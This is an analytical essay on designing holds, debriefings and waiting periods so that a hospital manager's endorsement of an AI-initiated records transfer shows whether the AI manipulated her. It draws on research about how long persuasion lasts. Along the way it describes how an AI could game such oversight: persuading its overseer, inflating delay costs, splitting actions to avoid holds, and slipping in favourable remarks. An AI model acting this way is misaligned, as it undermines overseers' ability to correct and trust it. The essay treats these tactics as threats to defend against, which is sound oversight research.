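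Laurin's participants had at most one vote among many in what happened to them. The manager personally let the transfer stand, so she has her own decision to justify as well as a new reality to get used to. If the records have already moved by day 30, we should expect her to endorse the decision more readily than if they hadn't, whether or not the AI manipulated her.

For example, suppose that with the transfer on hold, 10 of every 100 managers who chose freely would repudiate the decision, compared with 40 of every 100 whom the AI had manipulated. Suppose also that going ahead with the transfer reconciles half of the objectors in each group. Endorsements then rise from 90 to 95 among the free managers and from 60 to 80 among the manipulated ones, so an endorsement is weaker evidence that the choice was free. Repudiation is still four times as common among the manipulated managers, but the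 hospital hears it half as often. If the manager's transfer went ahead, the transfers in the comparison group must have gone ahead too.

Going ahead can also make people more likely to object, because they learn from experience what they bought. Shoppers returned 8.8% of US retail sales in 2012, far more than the share of contracts that buyers cancel, although Sovern cautions that the figure includes gifts and fraud. A manager who has watched the new supplier lose files will object, but to the outcome. During a hold there is no outcome yet for her to judge, so her answer is easier to interpret.

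A hold doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Laurin notes that people also rationalise changes they only expect. In three questionnaire studies, Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan found that people said they would do more to protect their interests, such as shopping around or buying a warranty, before a contract was final than after, even when the practical stakes were the same. So someone should tell the manager plainly that the transfer is still undecided. If she thinks it is settled and just starts later, the hospital will still have the delay but lose much of its benefit.

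### When to hold

Hold the action if the chance of repudiation, multiplied by the loss that holding would avoid, exceeds the cost of the delay:

*p × L > C*

Suppose another month with the old supplier would cost the hospital 50,000, and moving the records and then regretting it would cause an irreversible loss of 800,000. Holding the transfer is worthwhile if the chance that the manager will repudiate the decision is above 50,000 / 800,000, or 6.25%. At 10%, holding avoids an expected loss of 80,000, which is more than it costs. At 3%, it avoids only 24,000, so the transfer should go ahead.

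*L* covers only what a reversal can't restore, so the hospital can often make it smaller. If the old supplier keeps a complete copy and switching back would cost 100,000, the threshold rises to 50% and there is little reason to wait. The hospital could also copy the records across now and wait only to delete the originals. Sellers do something similar when they hold the goods until the right to cancel has expired. In the 1981 survey, 82% of buyers said their purchase arrived after the three days had passed, so in practice the American rule often works like a hold.

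*p* is harder to estimate, and the obvious sources all make it look too small. Suppose that managers at the hospital have repudiated 4% of past decisions, which is below the threshold, but that all of those actions had already gone ahead. If going ahead had reconciled half of the objectors, the rate under a hold would be 8%, and the hospital should hold. Consumer cancellation rates are a worse guide, because nobody asked those buyers whether they stood by their purchase. In a close call I would lean towards holding, because it also yields a cleaner answer, a benefit the formula leaves out.

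Someone other than the AI should estimate these numbers. A witness at the Commission's hearings described salesmen who said they couldn't offer the discount if they had to come back another day. Similarly, an AI trying to finish the job could claim that the delay would cost 500,000, which would raise the threshold to 62.5%. The AI also shouldn't be able to talk the manager out of the hold. One business in Sovern's survey told customers that they could give up their right to cancel and have the work start immediately.

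### When the AI is too fast or too busy

Some actions can't wait. If the AI detects an intruder on the hospital's network, a 30-day hold would do more harm than it could prevent. The hospital should let the AI act but require the version that is easiest to undo, such as disconnecting a server instead of wiping it. The hospital can still ask the manager later whether she endorses the action, but should give her endorsement less weight because the action has already happened.

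If the AI sends her 400 notices a month, she will stop reading them, and her silence won't show that she chose not to countermand its actions. For routine matters she can set a standing rule, such as letting the AI reorder supplies up to a fixed amount. That rule is a single decision, so it can wait for the test, like the transfer.

For the decisions she still makes one by one, the hospital can hold every action with a large irreversible loss until the test is done, and test a random sample of the rest. Someone other than the AI draws the sample after each objection window has closed, so that neither the AI nor the manager knows in advance which of these decisions will be tested. Otherwise the AI could pressure her only on decisions it knew would not be tested.

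If the hospital makes 400 decisions a month and holds one in 20, it gets 20 tests a month. If delaying one of these actions causes a sixteenth as much loss as it might prevent, the same ratio as for the transfer, the threshold is again 6.25%. If the first 47 tests all end in endorsement, the hospital can be 95% confident that the repudiation rate is below the threshold, and can let the rest of the actions go ahead. If 9 of the first 120 end in repudiation, the best estimate is 7.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The hospital would then be sensible to hold more of the actions until the estimate improves.

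A sample gives the rate for a whole class of decisions but can easily miss a single disastrous one, so actions that could cause large losses need a hold every time. The AI could avoid the hold by breaking a large action into small ones. If it moves the records one ward at a time, the hospital should add up the losses and treat all the wards as one transfer.

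## Removing the AI's influence before asking

Whether the records have moved or are still on hold, the manager's verdict on day 30 means little if the AI is still shaping it. IT can block the AI's messages to her in a few minutes. By then, though, its claims are in her memory, in the project files and in the heads of the people she has lunch with. Its influence can outlast the original conversation in at least five ways:

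- The AI stays in contact with her. It still runs the back office, so it writes to her every day about other things, and a good word for the new supplier can turn up in a report on bed linen. IT should bar it from raising the transfer with her, and a person should check its other messages to her until the test is over.
- She goes on believing what it told her. Someone has to correct the false claims one by one and add the true facts that the AI left out.
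- The AI wrote the records. If it produced the minutes, the supplier comparison and the project summary, she will meet its case again whenever she looks something up. The review should use the original contracts, service logs and invoices instead.
- It persuaded her colleagues too. The head of medical records may now repeat the AI's arguments as her own. The hospital should find out who else talked to the AI about the transfer, give them the same corrections, and keep them out of the review.
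- She has picked up its habits of judgment. After months of reading its assessments, she may judge every supplier by its outages and forget to ask about security. There is no single false statement to correct here, so she needs practice at judging suppliers without the AI, and someone has to check how she does.

Some of this influence fades with time, but waiting won't fix a spreadsheet.

### False impressions that outlive the facts

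*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic evidence on correction, from two experiments with 204 female students. Students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and then received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The experimenters then admitted this, and the students understood and accepted it. They still rated their own ability and predicted their future scores in line with the false feedback. Students who had only watched, and had overheard the debriefing, also kept their false impressions of the people they had watched.

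Ross and colleagues called this an outcome debriefing because it reveals only that the result was false. A process debriefing also explains how a false impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. The process debriefing was generally enough to remove the students' false beliefs about themselves.

The difference probably arises because people draw conclusions from a false fact and keep believing them after they learn it is false. A student who hears that she did well may decide that she is a good judge of people. The hospital manager may have inferred from the AI's figure of 11 outages that the old supplier's managers are careless. When she learns that there were only 4, she will correct the number but may keep her opinion of the managers. The debriefer should therefore warn her about this effect and ask what she concluded from each false claim.

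The debriefer also has to be specific. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a video of a theft and slipped two false details into the questions that followed. One question implied that the thief took a camera, when it was a wallet, and another that a woman's grey jacket was red. Some students then got no debriefing, while others got a typical one, which told them the study had contained misinformation. A third group got an enhanced version that explained how memory errors arise and named the camera but not the jacket. About a week later, many of the students who had originally accepted a false detail still did:

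| Debriefing | Still said "camera" | Still said "red jacket" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The same students heard the same careful explanation of memory errors, but it did almost nothing to correct the detail that nobody mentioned. So telling the manager that "some of the AI's figures were unreliable" would probably leave her still believing that there were 11 outages.

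Correction can also change what someone believes without removing the impression. Greenspan and Loftus describe an earlier study in which a suggestive interview led people to remember a childhood hot-air balloon ride that never happened. After a debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up. Another 38% believed in the ride less but still had traces of the memory, and one of them said, "But I really still have images of the balloon." The manager may likewise know the right number of outages and still picture a ward full of frozen screens.

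A bad mood can also persist after debriefing. In a dissertation on debriefing, Miketta left some participants out of a virtual ball game, supposedly played with other people. A debriefing said to be the most effective kind didn't repair their mood, and the after-effects lasted several hours. A few weeks should easily be long enough for such effects to fade, but they are a reason not to ask for the manager's verdict at the end of the debriefing session.

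### Why correction worked on conspiracy theories but not on essays

Two recent sets of experiments on AI seem to disagree about whether correction works at all.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on debatable subjects, many using a biased autocomplete tool. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that the tool's suggestions in the first experiment favoured standardised testing in schools. Users ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Even the users who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30%, shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

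The second experiment covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others right after, but neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most users thought the tool was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The effect isn't a fluke, since *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar shift in an experiment with 1,506 people.

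The more encouraging evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue either for or against it. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued in favour. Those people then read a notice saying that the AI might have made things up, and talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

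The results may disagree because people in the conspiracy studies had picked up false facts, which someone can name and refute. A person who has become slightly more supportive of the death penalty has no equivalent fact to retract. The quality of the correction may also matter. A short notice about bias resembles the typical debriefing that left most of Greenspan and Loftus's students still believing in the camera, whereas the fresh AI went through the errors one at a time. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a tailored conversation also reduced belief in new conspiracy theories more than control conditions that included a static fact sheet.

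The essay writers had also put the case into their own words, and Williams-Ceci mentions several ways this could change a person's mind. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer from the essay what they must think, or find that the arguments they wrote come to mind more easily. If any of these is right, telling people about the tool's bias comes too late, because their opinion already rests partly on their own essay.

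My guess is that the quality of the correction matters most, but giving the essay writers a full corrective conversation would test this. The manager's situation resembles both experiments. Her belief in the 11 outages is like a belief in a conspiracy theory, and a debriefer can refute it. The note she wrote during the 48 hours is more like an essay, and if her email program suggested half the sentences, she has something like the autocomplete problem too. She should write the note with every writing assistant turned off.

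### What a corrective conversation might miss or add

Costello and colleagues measured belief only right after the correction, so their result doesn't show that the correction's effect would last a month. The result has two other limits that matter for the hospital.

The correction targeted false claims, but an AI can also mislead with true ones. In their third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points. In the first two studies, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. The AI seems to have done this by picking suggestive facts and omitting their context. A debriefer who looked only for false statements would have found little to correct in those conversations. At the hospital, the debriefer also has to ask what the AI left out, such as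 the new supplier's own outages.

The correction may also introduce a new influence. People in the first study ended up more sceptical than they were before they encountered either AI. That was a good result because about nine in ten of the theories were false, but nobody knows in advance whether the manager was right to let the transfer go ahead. Suppose she would have rated the plan 60 out of 100 on her own, the AI raised her rating to 75, and a forceful debriefing lowered it to 50. If she would stop any plan she rated below 55, she would repudiate her choice after the debriefing, even though she would have let the plan stand without the AI.

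In the fourth study, the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people whom an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory, and those people kept their new doubts. This is some evidence that correction doesn't simply reverse whatever came before. But scepticism was the right answer in both groups, so we can't tell whether the correction removed the first AI's influence or added a push towards scepticism. The hospital could test this better by debriefing managers about a sound plan that an AI had described honestly and seeing whether they start objecting to it.

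### Warning people beforehand

Correction is imperfect, so it would help to limit the AI's influence in the first place. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that chatbots can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their views on housing policy or another political subject. Those who didn't get the warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side. The warning cut this movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

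This looks inconsistent with the failed warnings in the essay experiment. The reason may be that someone in a debate can discount each argument as it arrives, while someone accepting a suggested phrase doesn't think of it as an argument. The hospital's AI argued with the manager in a conversation, so a warning at the start of the 48 hours should help.

Warning people is easy enough to be worth doing, but it leaves about half of the AI's influence in place. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether a warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it just makes them discount every argument, some managers will stop plans they should have allowed.

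### Mistakes people keep making after the AI has gone

Correcting what an AI said may not remove its influence, because people can also learn a way of judging from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify images of made-up tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled most samples correctly but always got one type wrong. In the second experiment, people working with the AI misclassified 35% of that type. After the researchers took the AI away, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% among people who had never had its help. They also tended to repeat the AI's bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

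In the third experiment, the screen showed when the AI was off, but people's error rate fell only from 37% to 33%. About 81% of the participants said they had spotted some of the AI's mistakes, so noticing them wasn't much protection. Experience didn't help either, since people who first did the task alone got 7% of those samples wrong, but 37% once the AI was added.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar drift. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer, which was biased towards sad. They called 49.9% of the groups sad before using the AI and 61.4% sad by the last block of trials with it, even though they answered before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces. They were still seeing the AI's answers between judgments, so this shows that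 people learned its bias but not that the bias would last.

Another of their experiments did test people after the exposure had ended. People looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were white men. They then became more likely to pick a white man from a set of photographs as the probable financial manager. Looking at pictures of fractals had no such effect.

These experiments used simple tasks, and Vicente and Matute tested people in the same session, so they don't show that a manager would keep an AI's habits for 30 days. They do show that what people learn from an AI can persist after it is removed. Asking the manager whether the AI changed how she judges suppliers probably won't reveal much. In a task with moving dots, Glickman and Sharot's participants thought an accurate AI had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

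The hospital can test her judgment instead. It could give ten old supplier decisions with known results to her and to managers who have never worked with the AI. If her mistakes are mainly ones the AI would make, such as rejecting sound suppliers over one bad outage, the influence is still there. Telling her the result after each decision may also help her unlearn the habit.

### How people escaped chatbot-fed delusions

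The most extreme cases of lasting influence come from people whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion over weeks. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in those conversations and put the chance that the theory was true at close to zero.

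The following month, CNN reported on a man in upstate New York whom it called James. He had been building a computer system at home to free what he believed was a conscious being inside ChatGPT. He realised what had happened to him when he read the newspaper's article about Brooks.

Brooks needed a source outside the conversation, because when he asked the original chatbot whether it was misleading him, it kept doing so. James recognised the process in a stranger's story, without anyone having to refute his particular beliefs. His recovery looks a lot like the process debriefing that worked for Ross and colleagues. A debriefer could use the same approach by showing the manager an anonymous case of another person whom an AI had persuaded.

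Both men recovered and were willing to tell reporters about it, so their cases don't show how often these methods work. A second chatbot isn't dependable either, because one that tends to agree with users, or that was given the whole first conversation, might easily have agreed with Brooks.

### The debriefer can create the endorsement

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man in another room what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but many participants went to the highest level. Milgram later sent them a report on the research and a questionnaire. About 84% of those who replied said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, and just over 1% said they were sorry. In 1964 he used these figures to answer the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who had criticised how he treated his participants.

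The question began, "Now that I have read the report, and all things considered", so people answered after the man who had deceived them had explained why the experiment was worthwhile. About 84% of those who had obeyed to the end were glad to have taken part, as were about 84% of those who had defied the experimenter, so their answers did not show who had given in to the pressure.

In *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and colleagues examined participants' comments in the Yale archive and argued that people were happy because the experimenter had convinced them that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. Gina Perry, in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that many participants had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. Some found out only from the report, months later. The gladness may still have been sincere, but it was about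 taking part, and Milgram had helped to produce it. Someone can be glad to have learned something about themselves and still be ashamed of what they did.

Ordinary debriefings have a milder version of the same effect. Greenspan and Loftus's students rated their experience of the study at 3.7 out of 5 with no debriefing, 4.0 with the typical one and 4.2 with the enhanced one. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (1983) found that deceived students rated their experience more positively than students who hadn't been in a deception experiment. Some debriefers aim for this. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* lists "a positive regard for research participation" among its goals, which is reasonable for a psychology department but would invalidate the hospital's test.

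Neither the company that sold the hospital its AI nor a firm that sells audits of AI systems should debrief the manager. The vendor would like her to endorse her decision, and the auditor might prefer her to reject it. Even a neutral person will influence her somewhat, but the hospital can measure that influence in two ways.

One way to check whether the debriefing itself produces endorsements is to give the same session to a comparison group of managers who never talked to the AI. Greenspan and Loftus did this in their misinformation study, giving each kind of debriefing both to students who had seen the misinformation and to students who hadn't. If the comparison managers also like the transfer more after an hour with the debriefer, the session is producing some of the endorsements.

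The other is to assign debriefers at random. With 20 tests a month and two debriefers, each would see about 60 managers in half a year. If 54 of one debriefer's managers endorse their decisions and only 36 of the other's do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and at least one of the debriefers is affecting the answers.

### Who debriefs the manager, and with what

For the hospital, all this comes down to the following procedure.

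1. When the 48 hours begin, the manager gets a short written warning that the AI may be presenting one side of the case. She writes her note by hand or in a program without AI suggestions.
2. When the window closes, IT stops the AI from contacting her about the transfer and makes sure that it can't edit the saved chat log. An administrator lists everyone else who discussed the transfer with the AI.
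3. An internal auditor prepares the debriefing. This person had no part in choosing either supplier and doesn't report to anyone who did.
4. The auditor works from the chat log, both suppliers' service records, the contracts and phone calls to other hospitals that use the new supplier. The AI's summaries count as evidence of what it told people but never as evidence about the suppliers.
5. The transfer AI takes no part in the debriefing, and neither does any other system that runs on the same model or draws on the same stored notes. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, a fresh copy of GPT-4o could correct what GPT-4o had said because the bias came from the researchers' instructions. If the bias came from training, a copy would probably share it. The auditor may use another developer's AI to search the log for claims worth checking, but a person confirms each one against the original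 documents.
6. Within a week, the auditor debriefs the manager in person. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports an experiment in which corrections worked equally well whether people thought they came from an AI or an expert. Its lead author, Esther Boissin, thinks a human with the same knowledge could do about as well, though assembling it on the spot would be very hard. The auditor has several days to prepare.
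7. In the session, the auditor names each false claim and gives the correct fact, adds what the AI left out, and asks what the manager concluded from each claim. The auditor also explains that false impressions tend to survive correction, but gives no opinion on whether she should have allowed the transfer. Colleagues on the list get the same corrections separately.
8. During the rest of the 30 days, she works through the ten old supplier decisions without any AI.
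9. On day 30, someone other than the auditor meets her, and begins by asking how many outages the old supplier had last year. If she says 11, the debriefing hasn't worked, and the hospital should correct her again and put off asking for her verdict.

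## How long AI persuasion lasts and how long to wait

The auditor can correct the AI's claims in an afternoon. The rest of the 30 days is for any persuasion the correction missed to wear off, so the right length depends on how quickly persuasion fades. Several research teams have followed up with people weeks or months after an AI changed their minds. On political questions, between two fifths and two thirds of the change typically disappears within a month. The remainder seems to fade much more slowly.

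### Ten months after a short conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. In three of its experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human persuader for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

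The number of claims the AI made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation, seems to explain much of its lead. When the researchers limited it to replies of roughly 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

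In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone from these experiments back, and about two thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated their proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The plausible range for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some influence had probably survived. The range for the human persuaders includes zero. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models registered for the original experiments, which left them less room to pick a favorable analysis.

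A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Persuading someone to donate once therefore seems to have little effect on their next donation, although the data don't rule out the AI having kept up to 5 pence of its original 15-pence lead over the canvassers.

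The donation result is less relevant to the hospital than it looks. On day 30 the manager is judging a choice she has already made, not choosing a supplier from scratch. That is more like holding an opinion than making a new donation.

### What is left after a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models about political issues, for an average of nine minutes. In the first experiment, they contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of its effect remained. A conversation with GPT-4o also moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, so a manager who questions the AI at length probably has more influence to wear off than one who only reads the notice.

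Less of the effect lasted in a study of the 2024 US presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the candidates. Models arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points out of 100 towards her. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He added that social scientists rarely find any effect after a month.

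In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. This raised support for such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. When 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered again five weeks later, the effect was 0.206 points, 57% of the original. Other participants had watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and 56% of the video's effect remained.

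The similar results for the chatbot and the teacher suggest that AI persuasion fades about as fast as human persuasion. After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer.

What people heard in the meantime may partly explain why a third of the persuasive effect survived in one study and more than half in another. American voters saw a great deal of advertising and news about the candidates in the month before an election, while few people hear much about college tuition for immigrants. The hospital manager will hear even less about record storage. If persuasion fades because people hear competing messages, its effect on her will fade slowly unless the debriefing presents the other side.

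### Changes that had not faded

Some follow-ups found no fading. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with an AI reduced by about 20% people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. But the AI was arguing for the truth, so someone who looks into the moon landings afterwards will mostly find support for what it said. A manager who looks into the old supplier's outages will find that the AI exaggerated. The result may therefore overstate how long the effect of a false claim lasts.

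In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI conversation made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the estimated effect was 0.187 points both immediately and 14 days later, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could have shrunk by half.

Doubt about a particular belief can last too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations that made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident failed. This is a problem for the hospital because an AI can prevent a countermand just by making the manager less sure of her objection, without making her enthusiastic about the new supplier.

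In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had been strict and for strictness if they had been lenient. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

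When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 about two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people with complete data rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

The sample is small. A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own when people answer twice (regression to the mean). Even after a neutral chat, with no attempt at persuasion, people who had rated an act above 5 rated it significantly lower two weeks later.

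Teng and colleagues checked for this drift and concluded that the persuasion had lasted anyway. The immediate shift looks real, because the comparison ratings barely moved during the session. But for the persuasive chats, their overall index counts any move towards the middle as a success. For the neutral chats, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so much of the drift cancels out. It is therefore unclear how much of the two-week shift is due to persuasion.

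They also concluded that participants hadn't noticed the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to influence them and still like that person.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that one chatbot pushed people towards judging acts by rules, and that this shift had partly faded by the final measurement. Another chatbot pushed people towards judging acts by their consequences, and that shift hadn't faded significantly. Each group had only about 60 people.

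A 2025 University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, is unusual because it measured attitudes at several delays. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued for free trade and a legal market in kidneys, using four kinds of argument. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. At seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had a detectable effect, but at 18 weeks the four kinds taken together still had one.

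The kind of argument made no significant difference to how persuasive the chatbot was, so we can't conclude that stories last longest. The effect was probably shrinking in every group, and most groups were too small to show what was left. The thesis also found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their minds more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. So even if the manager no longer remembers what the AI argued, the hospital can't conclude that its influence has gone.

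### Fast at first, then slowly

Suppose that 39% of an effect is left after a month, the middle of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, and that the effect goes on fading at the same rate. After two months, 39% of 39% is left, or about 15%. After ten months the share is

*0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008*

which is less than a hundredth of one per cent. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. Even the bottom of their plausible range, 0.4 points, is about 3% of the original effect. Starting from the 57% that Chen and colleagues found at five weeks doesn't help much, because a constant rate would then leave less than 1% after ten months.

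The influence may instead fade quickly at first and then slowly. After losing 61% in the first month, it has to lose only about 11% of what remains each month to fall from 39% at one month to 14% at ten.

| Months since the conversation | Left if the rate never changes | Left if fading slows after the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 6% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 22% |
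| 10 | under 0.01% | 14% |

If the last column is roughly right, more of the persuasive effect fades in the first month of waiting than in the next nine combined. But the column is only a simple curve through two points from different experiments. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o, while the ten-month figure is for a mixture of mostly newer models, which were instructed to pack in information and were used in longer conversations about far fewer issues.

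The ten-month study didn't measure people's views after one month. Perhaps 82% of the effect remained then, and it kept losing 18% of what was left each month, which would also leave 14% after ten months. Comparing two studies can't settle this, but a single study could if it measured the views of similar people at one, three, six and ten months.

The averages also don't show how individuals changed. A remaining effect of 14% could mean that everyone kept a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest changed back. A mixture like the second would by itself make the average fade quickly at first and then slowly, because the people who change back easily do so early. It would also be worse for the hospital, because waiting another month wouldn't reverse the change in a manager who had been permanently persuaded.

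### When a message gets stronger with time

The persuasion discussed so far weakens with time, but psychologists have also found cases where it grows. In this "sleeper effect", a message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people forget their reason for doubting it sooner than they forget the message. Carl Hovland and colleagues described the first example in 1949. American soldiers had watched an army film about the Battle of Britain, and on some questions the film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

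In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that supposedly came from either a trustworthy source or a dubious one, such as *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but after four weeks the gap had disappeared. Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that the gap came back if they reminded people of the source just before asking their opinion again.

Other psychologists had trouble reproducing a genuine rise over time, and in 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald asked whether it was time to abandon the effect. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues reported a long series of experiments showing that it occurs only if people pay attention to the arguments and learn afterwards why they should distrust the source. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín came to a similar conclusion in a 2004 review of the research.

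Unfortunately, events at the hospital happen in that order. The manager spends 48 hours absorbing the AI's case, and within a week an auditor tells her what was wrong with it. By day 30 she may remember the outages better than the debriefing.

The follow-ups on AI show little sign of a sleeper effect, but they were poorly suited to detecting one. The effect requires people to discount the message at first, and participants in the study by Chen and colleagues were as persuaded by a chatbot that called itself an AI as by one that claimed to be human. Teng and colleagues did find that people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted significantly harsher punishments only at the two-week follow-up. But nobody had told them to distrust the chatbot, so they had no doubts to forget, and with 26 people the result may be chance.

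Just before asking the manager for her verdict, the interviewer should remind her which of the AI's claims were false and what the AI left out. This takes little effort and should restore the effect of the debriefing, much as Kelman and Hovland's reminder restored the effect of the source.

### Eight weeks of hints

Cutting off the AI entirely for a month is hard when it runs the back office, so it matters how much harm the AI's passing remarks can do. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

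Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-answer version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that if the laboratory results carried over to the real world, we should see AI persuasion working there, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that out-persuade experts. Tadepalli finds no evidence of this.

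This is reassuring about elections but less so about the manager. The AI notifies her of the transfer and she has to deal with it, so her 48 hours of questions are much more like the open conversation than the hints. The stealth result is more relevant to the cooling-off period, so a favorable remark about the new supplier in a report on bed linen probably won't ruin the test.

Blocking such remarks still makes sense. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the stealth version may have had far fewer chances to argue than the hospital's AI would.

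### Working with the AI every day

Nearly all these studies measured the opinions of people who talked to an unfamiliar AI, usually once, about something they didn't have to act on. An overseer makes decisions, has worked with the AI for months and may depend on it daily. No follow-up study has examined anyone in that position.

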